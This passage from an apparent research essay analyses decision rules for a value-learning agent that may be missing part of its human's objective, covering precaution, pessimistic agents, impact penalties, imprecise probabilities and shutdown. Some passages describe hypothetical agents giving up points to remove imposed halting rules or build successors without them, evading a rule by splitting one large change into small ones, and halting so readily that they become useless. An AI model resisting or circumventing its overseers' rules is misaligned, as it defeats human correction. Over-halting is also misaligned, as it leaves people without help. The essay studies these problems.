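The strong principle rules out even the study, because the study might find the worse hazard and leave her 2 points down. Grant and Quiggin find this perverse and propose a weaker principle. It allows a plan that risks bad surprises if the plan includes a fallback that limits the loss to less than the expected gain when no surprise occurs. Here the fallback is to abandon the project after a bad result, which limits the loss to 2, while the gain without a surprise is 8. They prove that the weaker principle outperforms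 the strong one whenever a bad surprise is less likely than not. With these numbers, it does so for any chance of a bad surprise below 80%.

Making a change reversible lets the agent act at levels of doubt that would otherwise stop it. In the running example, suppose that making a backup lowers the score by 2 points and that, if the catch-all is true, the person notices the problem and restores the old system, for a total loss of 5 points. The large change with a backup then scores 18(1 − r) − 5r. This is better than the large change without a backup once r passes 2/47, or about 4%, and better than the small change for every r below 1. The agent stops only when r exceeds 18/23, or about 78%.

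However, a backup restores only what it records. If the agent tracks the contents of files but not their arrangement on the screen, the restored system will seem identical to the agent but look different to the person. A change that the agent considers reversible may therefore be irreversible with respect to the objective it is missing.

### When any bad surprise is decisive

Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, derive caution of this kind from axioms about preference. Each state of the world has two versions, one in which something unforeseen can happen and one in which it cannot. The foreseen consequences are sums of money between a worst and a best amount. Two unforeseen consequences are also possible, one worse than every foreseen sum and one better. The decision-maker knows only that the probability of a surprise is between 0 and 1.

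According to their representation theorem, her preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when she ranks acts as follows. She ranks any act that might lead to the bad unforeseen consequence below getting the worst foreseen sum for certain. She ranks any act that might lead to the good one, but not the bad one, above getting the best foreseen sum for certain. All other acts fall in between. To compare acts within one of these groups, she replaces the unforeseen consequence with the worst or best foreseen sum and applies a form of expected utility that allows for the unquantifiable chance of surprise.

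If both changes in the running example could lead to unforeseen harm and the null action could not, this agent does nothing, whether r is 0.9 or one in a billion. The size of r is irrelevant, as in the drop-out argument, but for the opposite reason, since even the slightest exposure to unforeseen harm decides what the agent does.

That would stop almost any agent in an open-ended environment. Grant and Quiggin limit the precautionary principle to domains where surprises tend to be bad, such as poorly understood environmental and health risks. In scientific research, by contrast, they note that people hope for surprises. They also accept acts that are open to surprise if the outcome cannot fall below the worst foreseen sum. The designers of a value learner therefore still have to decide whether the large change is more like the health risks or the research, which is the same as deciding whether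 C(A) is negative.

### Keeping options open

Someone who does not know what she will want can keep her options open until she finds out. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain the idea with a dinner several months away. If a diner knew that she would want fish, a menu of fish and steak would be worth no more to her than a menu of fish alone. If she strictly prefers having both to having either one, she behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Under weak axioms, she values a menu x by

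V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), taking the maximum over the options b in x,

where each s is a possible future taste. Nobody has to list the tastes beforehand, because they come out of her preferences between menus. In *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992), Kreps reinterpreted this as a model of unforeseen contingencies.

Suppose the large change is irreversible and leaves only A available, while the null action leaves A, B and W. On objectives 1 and 2, A never does worse than the others, so keeping B and W available is worth nothing. If the person would still give up 3 points to keep all three, she is taking seriously some taste that is not on the agent's list. At r = 0.1, her answer implies that being able to choose again is worth 30 points on average if the catch-all is true. How many points she would give up is a useful question for designers to ask, because she can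 answer it without describing the missing taste.

Her answer covers only tastes she half expects. Ahn and Sarver (2013) use people's choices of menus, together with their later choices from those menus, to characterise when a person completely overlooks a taste that later appears. Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who prefer a shorter menu because they fear temptation, want to commit themselves for strategic reasons, or find long menus hard to analyse.

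Kreps's original result also leaves the diner's future tastes uncertain. A diner who prefers longer menus might have future tastes that each favor one dish and rank the others equally, or tastes that rank every dish strictly, and she would choose the same menus either way. Dekel and colleagues remove this ambiguity by letting menus include lotteries over dishes and requiring each future taste to follow expected utility.

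They do not settle whether the tastes in the formula are truly unforeseen. An agent that can list every way it might come to value its options has arguably foreseen everything that matters. This suggests a way for the value learner to represent part of the catch-all. Even an objective that it cannot express as a function of outcomes assigns scores to A, B and W, and the agent can easily represent those three numbers. It could spread its residual credence over such triples, for example (−60, 10, 0) and (40, 10, 0), and C would then be an ordinary average. The agent would still need a reason to choose one distribution of credence over another. Triples for today's options also would not help it evaluate tomorrow's, because without the missing concept it cannot tell which new options resemble the old ones.

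### Planning for the worst

AI researchers have built caution into an agent's decision rule. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from numerical rewards. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It defers to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe, when the mentor seems likely to achieve much more or when the agent's own worst-case expected reward is zero.

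The main safety result is that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, provided that its models are complex enough to detect the event. This holds because the true model of the world has a possible twin that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, the evidence cannot separate the two models, so the twin keeps its probability relative to the true one. If the twin is in the set of models the agent considers, every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

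The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. For example, if the twin's prior is one in a thousand, designers who want the chance of failure to be at most 1% need β = 0.99999. An event that takes a long description may have a twin with a much lower prior, and then β must be even closer to 1.

The result is attractive when an objective is missing because nobody has to define the harm. If nobody has ever rearranged the person's files, a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves them alone, even if it has no idea why she would mind. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. The agent can even do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns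 to pick heads more than half the time.

The protection covers beneficial unprecedented events as well as harmful ones. In a corollary titled "Change is useless", Cohen and Hutter state that an unprecedented event will probably have no instrumental value to the agent. The theorems assume that the true model of the world is among the agent's models, and no tractable version of the agent exists for complex environments. Cohen and Hutter also mention earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

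Applied to objectives, the same rule can change the agent's choice abruptly. Suppose β is 0.95 and the agent treats the catch-all as one hypothesis with scores of −50, −5 and 0. While r is below 0.05, the listed objectives cover enough of the agent's belief that it ignores the catch-all and finds A and B equally good in the worst case. When r reaches 0.05, the catch-all enters the set and the agent does nothing. An agent that maximised expected utility with the same scores would still give A 16.5 points at r = 0.05. Ranking actions by their worst case over ranges of probabilities and utilities raises further questions that belong to imprecise probability.

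### Penalties on lost options

If designers discover that they gave an agent the wrong objective, they can correct it, but the correction achieves nothing if the agent has already made the right objective impossible to pursue. Turner and colleagues responded with a penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The agent receives a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main one. For each auxiliary goal, it compares how well it could pursue that goal after an action with how well it could pursue it after the null action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, state the rule as

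score(a) = main reward − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(W)|,

where Qᵢ is the best result the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version also divides the penalty by a scaling factor.

Suppose that the differences add up to 10 for the large change and 1 for the small one. A then scores 20 − 10λ and B scores 10 − λ, so the agent switches to B when λ passes 10/9 and halts when λ passes 10. The catch-all gives the same choices if it assigns each action a loss of five points per unit of penalty and λ equals 5r/(1 − r). The agent then switches when r passes 2/11 and halts when r passes 2/3. The penalty is therefore equivalent to a set of beliefs about the unknown objective, and once the loss per unit is fixed, choosing λ is equivalent to choosing r.

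The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble the true objective. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later work by Turner, reports that randomly generated goals made agents behave conservatively while still doing their task in a range of small grid worlds. This is plausibly because many goals depend on the same things. An agent that breaks a disk can then do almost nothing with the files on it, so nearly any set of goals would include some that become harder to achieve.

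This works only for losses that affect some auxiliary goal. An agent that does not track how files are arranged can scramble them without penalty, however many random goals it has. The rule also penalizes gains in ability, which discourages the agent from gathering power but also penalizes it for repairing a broken part.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different objection, that the futures the penalty protects are the agent's own options. An agent that can restore the old files at any time has lost none of these options, even if the person doesn't know how to ask for the files. The paper proposes that the agent pursue its goal only in ways acceptable to the recipient, much as Grant and Quiggin's decision-maker screens plans before ranking them.

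Overman and Bayati note that the original method requires the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts λ as losses appear. This controls the rate of harm only if somebody can recognise and record the losses.

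### Choosing the null action

All these methods compare other actions with one they treat as safe. The null action scores 0 only by convention, so it can still be harmful. If the person's disk is about to fail and the large change would move her files to a new one, leaving the system alone destroys them. Under the convention, this danger appears as a high positive value of C(A), and the agent should make the large change for any r.

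*Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle* (Quiggin, 2013) applies the precautionary principle to a case in which inaction is the risky course. Quiggin argues that the status quo in his theory with Grant means the option free of surprises, rather than business as usual. Continued emissions could release methane from the tundra or the deep oceans, or shut down the currents that drive the Gulf Stream. He considers the cost of cutting emissions well understood, and estimates that a 90% cut between 2010 and 2050 would cost about 3% of GDP, roughly a year of economic growth. The secure option is therefore to stabilise the climate, which means rebuilding much of the energy system. By the same reasoning, the secure option for an agent that maintains a person's computer may be to keep maintaining it.

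Designers of impact penalties also disagree about the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) starts from the point that "good" and "bad" have meaning only relative to a reference. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may be penalized for changes it did not cause. A stepwise inaction baseline instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is not penalized repeatedly for the same effect and is never penalized for doing nothing.

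That last property causes trouble when the agent is partway through a task. Suppose it has moved half the person's files when new evidence raises r to 0.7. It can finish the large change, put the files back, or stop.

| Option halfway through the change | Score on the listed objectives | Score if the catch-all is true | Expected utility at r = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish | 20 | −50 | −29 |
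| Put the files back | −3 | −8 | −6.5 |
| Stop | −40 | −45 | −43.5 |

Once a system is half moved, stopping is the worst option, because a half-moved system is bad on almost any objective, listed or not. Yet stopping is the option that carries no penalty when the baseline is stepwise inaction. Halting when r exceeds 2/3 was the correct rule before the agent began, but it is now the most harmful rule the agent could follow. An agent that may have to halt later should start by dividing a large change into stages that each leave the system working.

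Halting also limits what the agent can learn. At r = 0.7 the small change has an expected utility of −0.5, so the agent leaves the system alone, never sees how the person would react, and gets no evidence that could lower r. But suppose her reaction to the small change would reveal whether one of the listed objectives is true, and the agent could then make the large change for a total of 20. The expected utility of trying the small change is then 0.3 · 20 − 0.7 · 5 = 2.5, and trying it remains better than halting until r reaches 0.8. An agent that always halts avoids every harm that comes from acting, but it is useless to the person who wanted its help.

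Grant and Quiggin argue in their 2014 paper that it is self-contradictory for a limited agent to try to calculate the best balance between caution and usefulness. Choosing the balance is another decision with the same limits, and the agent cannot judge the value of further thought without estimating what that thought would turn up.

### Imposed and endorsed halting

An agent endorses a halting rule if following it is best by the agent's own beliefs and utilities. With scores of −50, −5 and 0 under the catch-all, an agent would endorse the rule "do nothing when r exceeds 2/3", because doing nothing then has the highest expected score. Designers might instead impose the rule "do nothing when r exceeds 0.05". At r = 0.1 the agent expects 13 points from the large change, which this rule makes it forgo, so it has a reason to give up as many as 13 points to remove the rule or build a successor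 without it.

Grant and Quiggin's theory has the same tension. By the decision-maker's own model, a rule that departs from maximising expected utility can never raise her expected payoff and will generally lower it. In the example of the project, she sees the study as a waste of 2 points. Her only reason to follow the precautionary principle is that she has concluded, by induction, that her model is incomplete. Grant and Quiggin compare the rule to advice from an outsider who knows the full problem. People can follow advice that they could not have worked out for themselves, but a machine that acts on its own expected utilities can use such advice only by including it when it calculates them. The agent in the running example would have to accept the adviser's figures for r and C, and would then endorse the rule.

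Such an agent would preserve its beliefs rather than the threshold of 2/3, giving a successor the same estimates of r and C and the ability to revise them. This is desirable if the estimates are good, since the agent will stop halting once it has found the missing objective. But if it mistakenly estimates C(A) at +50, it will see no reason to halt, and its own reasoning will not reveal the mistake. An imposed rule still applies in that case, provided the agent cannot remove it. Carey requires the same of a shutdown module.

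Imposed rules also need definitions, and agents can get around them. If a rule forbids large changes, an agent can make ten small ones instead. If each loses 5 points under the catch-all, together they lose 50, as much as the large change would. An agent that merely obeyed the rule would have no reason to add up these losses, as an agent that believed in them would.

Grant and Quiggin's model of regulation suggests a rule that could make an agent look for what it has missed. A company proposes a project that will benefit it, and others will bear any damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, a company that suspects hidden hazards has no reason to pay for a study, which can only lead to rejection. If the regulator rejects any project without a reassuring study, the company will pay for one when the project is valuable enough. Designers could likewise block large changes until the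 agent has investigated how they might affect things outside its list of objectives. Because the agent gains from approval, someone else has to judge the investigation. A report that uses only the features the agent already tracks will leave out the effects it was supposed to find.

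## Imprecise probabilities and utilities for the unknown objective

Cautious rules require a value for C(a), the expected utility of action a if the catch-all is true. Designers who cannot justify −50 cannot justify −20 or +30 either, but they can let the agent hold many values at once. Imprecise probability represents a belief with a set of probability functions, or an interval, instead of the single number used in the standard theory. The usual reason, which *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) takes from the philosopher James M. Joyce, is that a belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it.

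The difficult case is an agent that knows its list of objectives may be incomplete but doesn't know what is missing. An agent that knew what was missing would not need imprecise probabilities or utilities. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which deals with agents learning causal models, points out that such an agent could simply move a little probability onto the missing models.

### An uncertain credence and an uncertain value

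The residual credence r and the value C can each be imprecise, with different effects. Suppose r is between 0.1 and 0.5, and C has the cautious values of −50 for the large change (A), −5 for the small change (B) and 0 for the null action (W). As r rises, A's score falls from 13 to −15 and B's from 8.5 to 2.5, so A leads at the low end of the range and B at the high end. But if C is the same for every action, A leads B at every r below 1. A range for r therefore helps only if the agent already has some idea of how C differs between actions.

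A range for C represents the missing utilities themselves. Suppose the agent has a definite r but knows only that each action is worth between −50 and 50 if the catch-all is true. Each action's score is then an interval.

| r | A | B | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 16.5 to 21.5 | 7 to 12 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 13 to 23 | 4 to 14 | −5 to 5 |
| 0.5 | −15 to 35 | −20 to 30 | −25 to 25 |

The intervals don't show which combinations of values are possible. Here any combination is admissible, so A may be worth 50 while B is worth −50, or the reverse. If the agent instead required the three values to be equal, the table would look the same, but A would rank first under every admissible belief.

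### Maximin

Maximin ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over the admissible beliefs and utilities. The lowest scores are

A: 20(1 − r) − 50r

B: 10(1 − r) − 50r

W: −50r.

Every action loses the same 50r, so the residual cancels again and A always ranks first, even at r = 0.99. An optimist who ranked actions by their highest scores would also choose A, because every action then gains 50r. Extreme pessimism about the unknown objective has no effect on the choice if it applies equally to every action.

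This equality fails under the earlier convention that W scores 0 under every objective. Maximin then chooses A when r is below 2/7, where 20 − 70r is positive, and W when r is above 2/7. It never chooses B, because A and B have the same worst case under the catch-all and A does better on the listed objectives. As r increases, the agent therefore switches directly from the large change to no change.

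### Maximality and the threshold of 1/11

Maximality prefers one action to another only if it does better on every admissible belief and utility. With W's value also ranging from −50 to 50, the worst case for A against B is the one in which the catch-all favours B by 100 points. So A beats B only if

10(1 − r) > 100r,

which means while r is below 1/11, or about 9%. B beats W up to the same threshold. A beats W while 20(1 − r) is greater than 100r, up to r = 1/6. Between 1/11 and 1/6 the agent can rule out doing nothing but cannot rank the two changes, and above 1/6 it cannot rank any of the three. If r is imprecise as well, the top of its range has to be below 1/11 for A to beat B.

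Having no preference here is different from being indifferent. An agent indifferent between A and B will choose B if B improves by one point. At r = 0.5, however, A's lead over B could be anything from −45 to 55, and one more point for B only shifts that range to −46 to 54, so the agent still has no preference.

The agent still has to act. Benavoli and colleagues cite work that models people as deciding in two stages, first narrowing the options to those that no other option beats and then applying a secondary criterion. A machine can do the same, but above 1/11 the secondary criterion determines what it does.

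| Secondary criterion | r below 1/11 | r between 1/11 and 1/6 | r above 1/6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best on the listed objectives | A | A | A |
| Smallest change | A | B | W |

With the first criterion, the agent behaves as if it had no catch-all. With the second, it becomes more cautious as r rises, though its beliefs don't imply that small changes are safer. The range was meant to avoid that assumption, but designers who choose the second criterion bring it back.

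### Ranges that differ between actions

Asking the person is a more promising option because it changes the range. As before, fix W at 0 and suppose that the person knows what A is worth to her under the catch-all and blocks it by mistake 5% of the time under the listed objectives. Since she blocks A whenever it would harm her, asking is never worth less than 0 under the catch-all. The lowest score for asking is 19(1 − r) and the lowest for A is 20 − 70r, so maximin recommends asking once r exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

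Maximality is less decisive. Under one admissible belief, A is certain to be worth 50 if the catch-all is true, so asking only adds the risk of a mistaken block. The agent therefore has no preference between asking and going ahead when r is above 1/51, although it prefers asking to doing nothing for every r below 1.

Maximin can also recommend asking someone whose answer carries no information. If the person's answer is random under the catch-all, it still stops the change half the time, which halves the worst expected loss from 50 to 25. Maximin then recommends asking whenever r is between 1/26 and about 0.43. An agent that thought gains and losses equally likely would see no value in a random answer, but maximin uses the worst case, where the change is certain to be bad and any chance of stopping it reduces the expected loss.

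Suppose the two changes also have different ranges under the catch-all: A is worth between −50 and 50, and B between −5 and 5, while W is worth exactly 0. Maximin uses the lower ends, so it switches from A to B at r = 2/11 and from B to W at r = 2/3, as an agent with exactly those values would. Under maximality, A beats B until r reaches 2/13, but B never beats A, because A might be worth 50.

An agent that follows maximality can prefer B at some higher r only if it believes that A's best value under the catch-all is below B's worst. If A's range were −50 to −20 and B's −5 to 5, the agent would prefer B once r passed 0.4. The agent needs evidence for such ranges, but the evidence doesn't have to cover every action. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) includes a kind of hypothesis that puts a lower bound on the expected result of one recommended action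 and doesn't constrain the results of any others. A person who says "you can always tidy the small things" has given the agent such a lower bound for small changes.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

A similar gap appears in the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies an idealised agent called AIXI. AIXI considers a vast class of computable hypotheses about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. Each hypothesis comes from a program, and some programs stop producing predictions partway through a history. No algorithm can identify all of these beforehand, so the agent has to include them. If a hypothesis assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the two possible next observations and then stops, the remaining 0.2 is not assigned to any observation.

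*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two ways to interpret the missing probability. Earlier work treated it as the chance that the agent dies. An agent with a general utility function then needs a utility for each history that breaks off. The alternative is to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next. The defective hypothesis then represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, which contains every way of dividing the missing 0.2 among the possible continuations.

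The agent can turn this set into a single number with the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility u is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability the hypothesis definitely assigns to getting at least b. Suppose a history can be worth 30, 10 or 0, and the hypothesis gives the first two probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The probability of at least 10 is 0.8 and that of 30 is 0.5, so the integral is 10 · 0.8 + 20 · 0.5 = 18. This is also what the agent would expect if the missing 0.2 all went to the outcome worth 0. In general, the Choquet integral here equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set, so an agent that maximises it follows maximin.

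Wyeth and Hutter prove that this recovers AIXI's standard value function when the possible rewards form a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. The worst continuation then gives zero reward forever, which has the same value as dying with the rewards collected so far.

The two interpretations can differ if 0 is not a possible reward. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has an even chance of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. If the end of predictions means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1, so the agent prefers action 1. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step. This adds 2/3 to the value of always choosing action 2, for a total of 4/3, so the agent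 prefers action 2.

Ignorance also has an advantage in computability. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce ever higher estimates that converge on it, even if it cannot compute how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the utility function is non-negative and both it and the distribution over histories are lower semicomputable. The same holds for the value of the best policy. If rewards can be negative, the standard value with death is not lower semicomputable in general. But death allows a wider range of preferences, because the agent can give an interrupted history any utility, while the Choquet integral always gives it the utility of its worst continuation.

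The options for handling missing probability closely match those for the catch-all. A common proposal, due to Ray Solomonoff, ignores the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescales the rest, as an agent does when it deletes the catch-all. Wyeth and Hutter say that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a better-justified way to rescale.

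AIXI, however, has a utility function that covers every continuation, so the worst one has a definite utility even when its probability is unknown. An agent with a missing objective can describe the outcome but has no utility function to supply the lower bound. Missing probability also depends on what the agent does. In the two-action example, half the probability disappears each time the agent chooses action 2 and none when it chooses action 1, so a pessimist has a reason to treat the actions differently. The residual credence r, by contrast, is the same for A, B and W, and their equal ranges give a pessimist no reason to distinguish them.

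### Choices made in sequence

Critics also object that imprecise agents can defeat their own purposes through a series of choices. Let A⁺ be the large change with an extra benefit worth 1 point on every objective. At r = 0.5, maximality ranks A⁺ above A but cannot rank either against B. An agent that plans to do A⁺ may therefore swap that plan for B, and then swap B for A, which is worse than A⁺ under every admissible belief.

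The usual reply is that nothing in the agent's preferences forces it to make either swap. It can compare whole sequences of swaps at the start and reject any that ends in A while A⁺ is available. This works, but the agent has to remember what it has given up. Two agents with the same beliefs, both holding B, may then respond differently to an offer of A because only one of them once held A⁺.

Maximin can also make an agent abandon its plan when it learns something. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/3 to the listed objectives. The other 2/3 is divided in unknown proportions between a wish to keep the current layout and a wish to get fewer notifications. Two plans are available, and both reduce notifications.

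| | Listed objectives | Layout | Notifications | Lowest expected score beforehand | Lowest expected score once notifications are ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upgrade plan | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Layout plan | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 0 |

Before the person answers, the agent prefers the layout plan, even for the case where she says that notifications do not bother her. If she says so, the agent updates every probability function in its set and switches to the upgrade plan. An agent that foresaw this switch would give up as many as 3.3 points to avoid hearing her answer.

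In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. Its update rule is meant to prevent such reversals. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe it and build a small working version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent's belief is a set of pairs, each consisting of a scaled probability measure λμ and an offset b. Each pair gives a return f the value λ · E_μ[f] + b, and the agent ranks policies by the lowest value any pair gives them. When an observation rules out a branch of events, ordinary updating discards what the agent would have earned there, while infra-Bayesian updating adds it to the offset.

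In the example, if the layout wish had probability 0, then notifications had probability 2/3, and that branch would have earned about 6.7 points. If the agent carries these points over, the layout plan scores 6.7 whatever the proportions, and the upgrade plan scores between 3.3 and 10. The agent keeps to the layout plan. This makes it consistent, but its choice depends on points from a possibility it now knows to be false.

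Infra-Bayesianism also distinguishes uncertainty that the agent averages over with weights from uncertainty that it leaves open and judges by the worst case. A designer has to decide which kind applies to the catch-all. If the agent uses r as a weight and leaves only C open between −50 and 50, it chooses A, as above. If it also leaves open whether its list is complete, all three actions tie with a worst case of −50. Fixing W at 0 breaks the tie in favour of doing nothing.

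Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a choice between two arms of a gambling machine, one of which paid out more often. In some simulated worlds, that arm also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. Regret is the agent's expected shortfall compared with the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

| Share of worlds with a trap | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
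| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% credence in a trap | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% credence in a trap | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% credence in a trap | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the dangerous worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right credence, but in the safe worlds it gave up most of what it could have gained. All of these agents had the trap among their hypotheses. The experiment therefore shows that worst-case planning can protect an agent against a wrong probability, which is easier than accounting for a hypothesis nobody has thought of.

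In another of their tests, the agent knows only that the first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both probabilities may change at every step. Maximin always picks the second arm, even if the first keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because an adversary might be setting the probabilities. An agent serving a cooperative person has less reason to refuse to learn. If it kept its range for C at −50 to 50 however often she welcomed its changes, it would be treating her as a possible adversary.

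### People with incomplete preferences

The agent may also face a person who has no complete ranking of options for it to learn. Benavoli and colleagues model someone who judges options by several utilities and has no fixed way to trade them off. In a simulated example, the first option scores 9.1 and 8.88 on her two utilities, a second scores 9.47 and 3.05, and a third scores 7.25 and 1.79. She rejects the third in favour of the second, which is better on both utilities, but she cannot choose between the first and the second. Their two rules for such a person correspond to maximality and E-admissibility. E-admissibility is stricter and keeps an option only if it is best on at least one utility.

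Developers who train language models on human preferences usually make people pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this makes a rational person look irrational. Suppose she weighs two utilities about equally, but her weight on the first varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one option is better by 6 points on the first utility and worse by 4 on the second, she picks it when that weight is above 0.4, which happens about 84% of the time, and picks the other option the rest of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility will attribute the reversals to error. Their earlier result shows that a robot that has no uncertainty of its own and thinks she makes errors never finds it best to defer to her.

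The proposed remedy is to let the human say that two options are incomparable. The robot then learns a list of utilities instead of one. The human is assumed to keep the status quo unless the robot's proposal is better. If she makes no errors in judgment, no other option is better for the robot than deferring to her, whether or not it is uncertain. If she makes errors and the robot has no uncertainty, some other option is always better than deferring. If she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether deferring is best depends on the case.

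Incomplete preferences can describe a person torn between aims the agent knows about, but they don't give the agent scores for the catch-all, which covers the aims it doesn't know about. Suppose the person in the running example cares about both objectives 1 and 2 and has no fixed trade-off between them. A scores 30 on objective 1 and B scores 10, and both score 10 on objective 2, so A is at least as good on both. Only a further utility that the agent has not listed could put B ahead. Benavoli and colleagues also distinguish imprecise preferences from imprecise learning. In reply to critics who want AI systems to learn with sets of probabilities, they point out that an ordinary Bayesian learner can learn that a person's preferences are incomplete.

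For shutdown they drop another standard assumption, the Archimedean property, which rules out one value being infinitely greater than another. A bonus for obeying a shutdown command would have to exceed anything the robot could gain by continuing, and since the robot may do any number of tasks, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus would make the differences between tasks negligible, leaving the robot unable to choose among them. They therefore use a lexicographic utility, which compares obedience first and considers the value of the task only when two options are equally obedient. Such an agent obeys a shutdown command whatever r is, but someone has to give the command first, and the ordering gives the agent no reason to doubt its own list.

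### How wide the range should be

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, defends very wide ranges in a neighbouring debate about people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni gives the catch-all a set of possible values, compares strategies by a rule like maximality, and concludes that no strategy is better than another on these grounds. In one example, which uses deliberately rough guesses, research on keeping untrusted AI systems under control changes the chance that human-disempowering AIs lock in their values by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and the chance of "every other possibility" by between −2.1 and +2.6. The research does good on some of these estimates and harm on others.

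DiGiovanni gives two reasons for such wide ranges. People can only coarsely describe even the possibilities they know about, and they have very little to go on when judging the rest. The unknown possibilities are even harder to judge because people notice what interests them or supports what they already want to do, so what they have found is a poor guide to what they have missed. A value learner has a similar problem if the person it serves complains about unwelcome changes more readily than she mentions welcome ones. The wishes it discovers will then mostly count against change, and it cannot tell how much to correct for this.

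Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, doubt that reasonable beliefs are this imprecise. They would exclude, for example, any belief on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that this underestimates how badly an intervention can backfire. The dispute is still open. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited essays against the argument and offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry. *a case for ignoring unawareness 1* argues that someone can have reason to prefer an action for its consequences even if it is not better on every admissible belief. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* notes that DiGiovanni's standard refers to a better-informed evaluator's verdict, which one may be able to reach indirectly. An altruist concerned with the whole future has no such evaluator to consult,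 but the agent in the running example may be working for one.

DiGiovanni also accepts that people can often be precise enough to choose in local matters, and managing one person's system is closer to a local matter. The ranges may therefore be narrower, but their ends still matter a lot. If every action is worth between −m and m under the catch-all, A beats B as long as r is below 5/(5 + m).

| Range under the catch-all | A beats B while r is below | A beats W while r is below |
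| --- | --- | --- |
| −5 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| −50 to 50 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| −500 to 500 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| No limits | never, for any r above 0 | never, for any r above 0 |

DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, but sees no reason to respond with a more arbitrary guess. This is a fair reply if the aim is to describe a vague state of mind. It helps designers less, because they have to specify the ends and will get a different machine for each choice.

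They can sometimes narrow the range by changing the action. With W at 0, maximality ranks the large change above doing nothing only while r is below 2/7, or about 29%. The backup described earlier raises this limit to about 78% if it preserves whatever the person cares about.

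## Poor model fit as a signal that the true objective is missing

Each objective on an agent's list gives a probability for what the person does, so each of her actions is evidence about whether the list is complete. If all of these probabilities are far lower than the true objective should give, the agent has reason to doubt the whole list, even if it doesn't know what is missing.

### Surprise and expected surprise

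A low probability means little by itself. Any particular run of 100 flips of a fair coin has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so anyone who watches a fair coin for that long will see something equally improbable. The useful comparison is with the probability that the data would typically have if the hypothesis were true. Arbital's *Strictly confused*, a page from an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to create, uses the phrase in its title for a hypothesis that does much worse than this. A commenter on the page defines the surprise of data d under hypothesis H as

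s(d) = −log P(d | H).

The expected surprise, or entropy, is the average of s(d) over all possible data, weighted by their probabilities under H.

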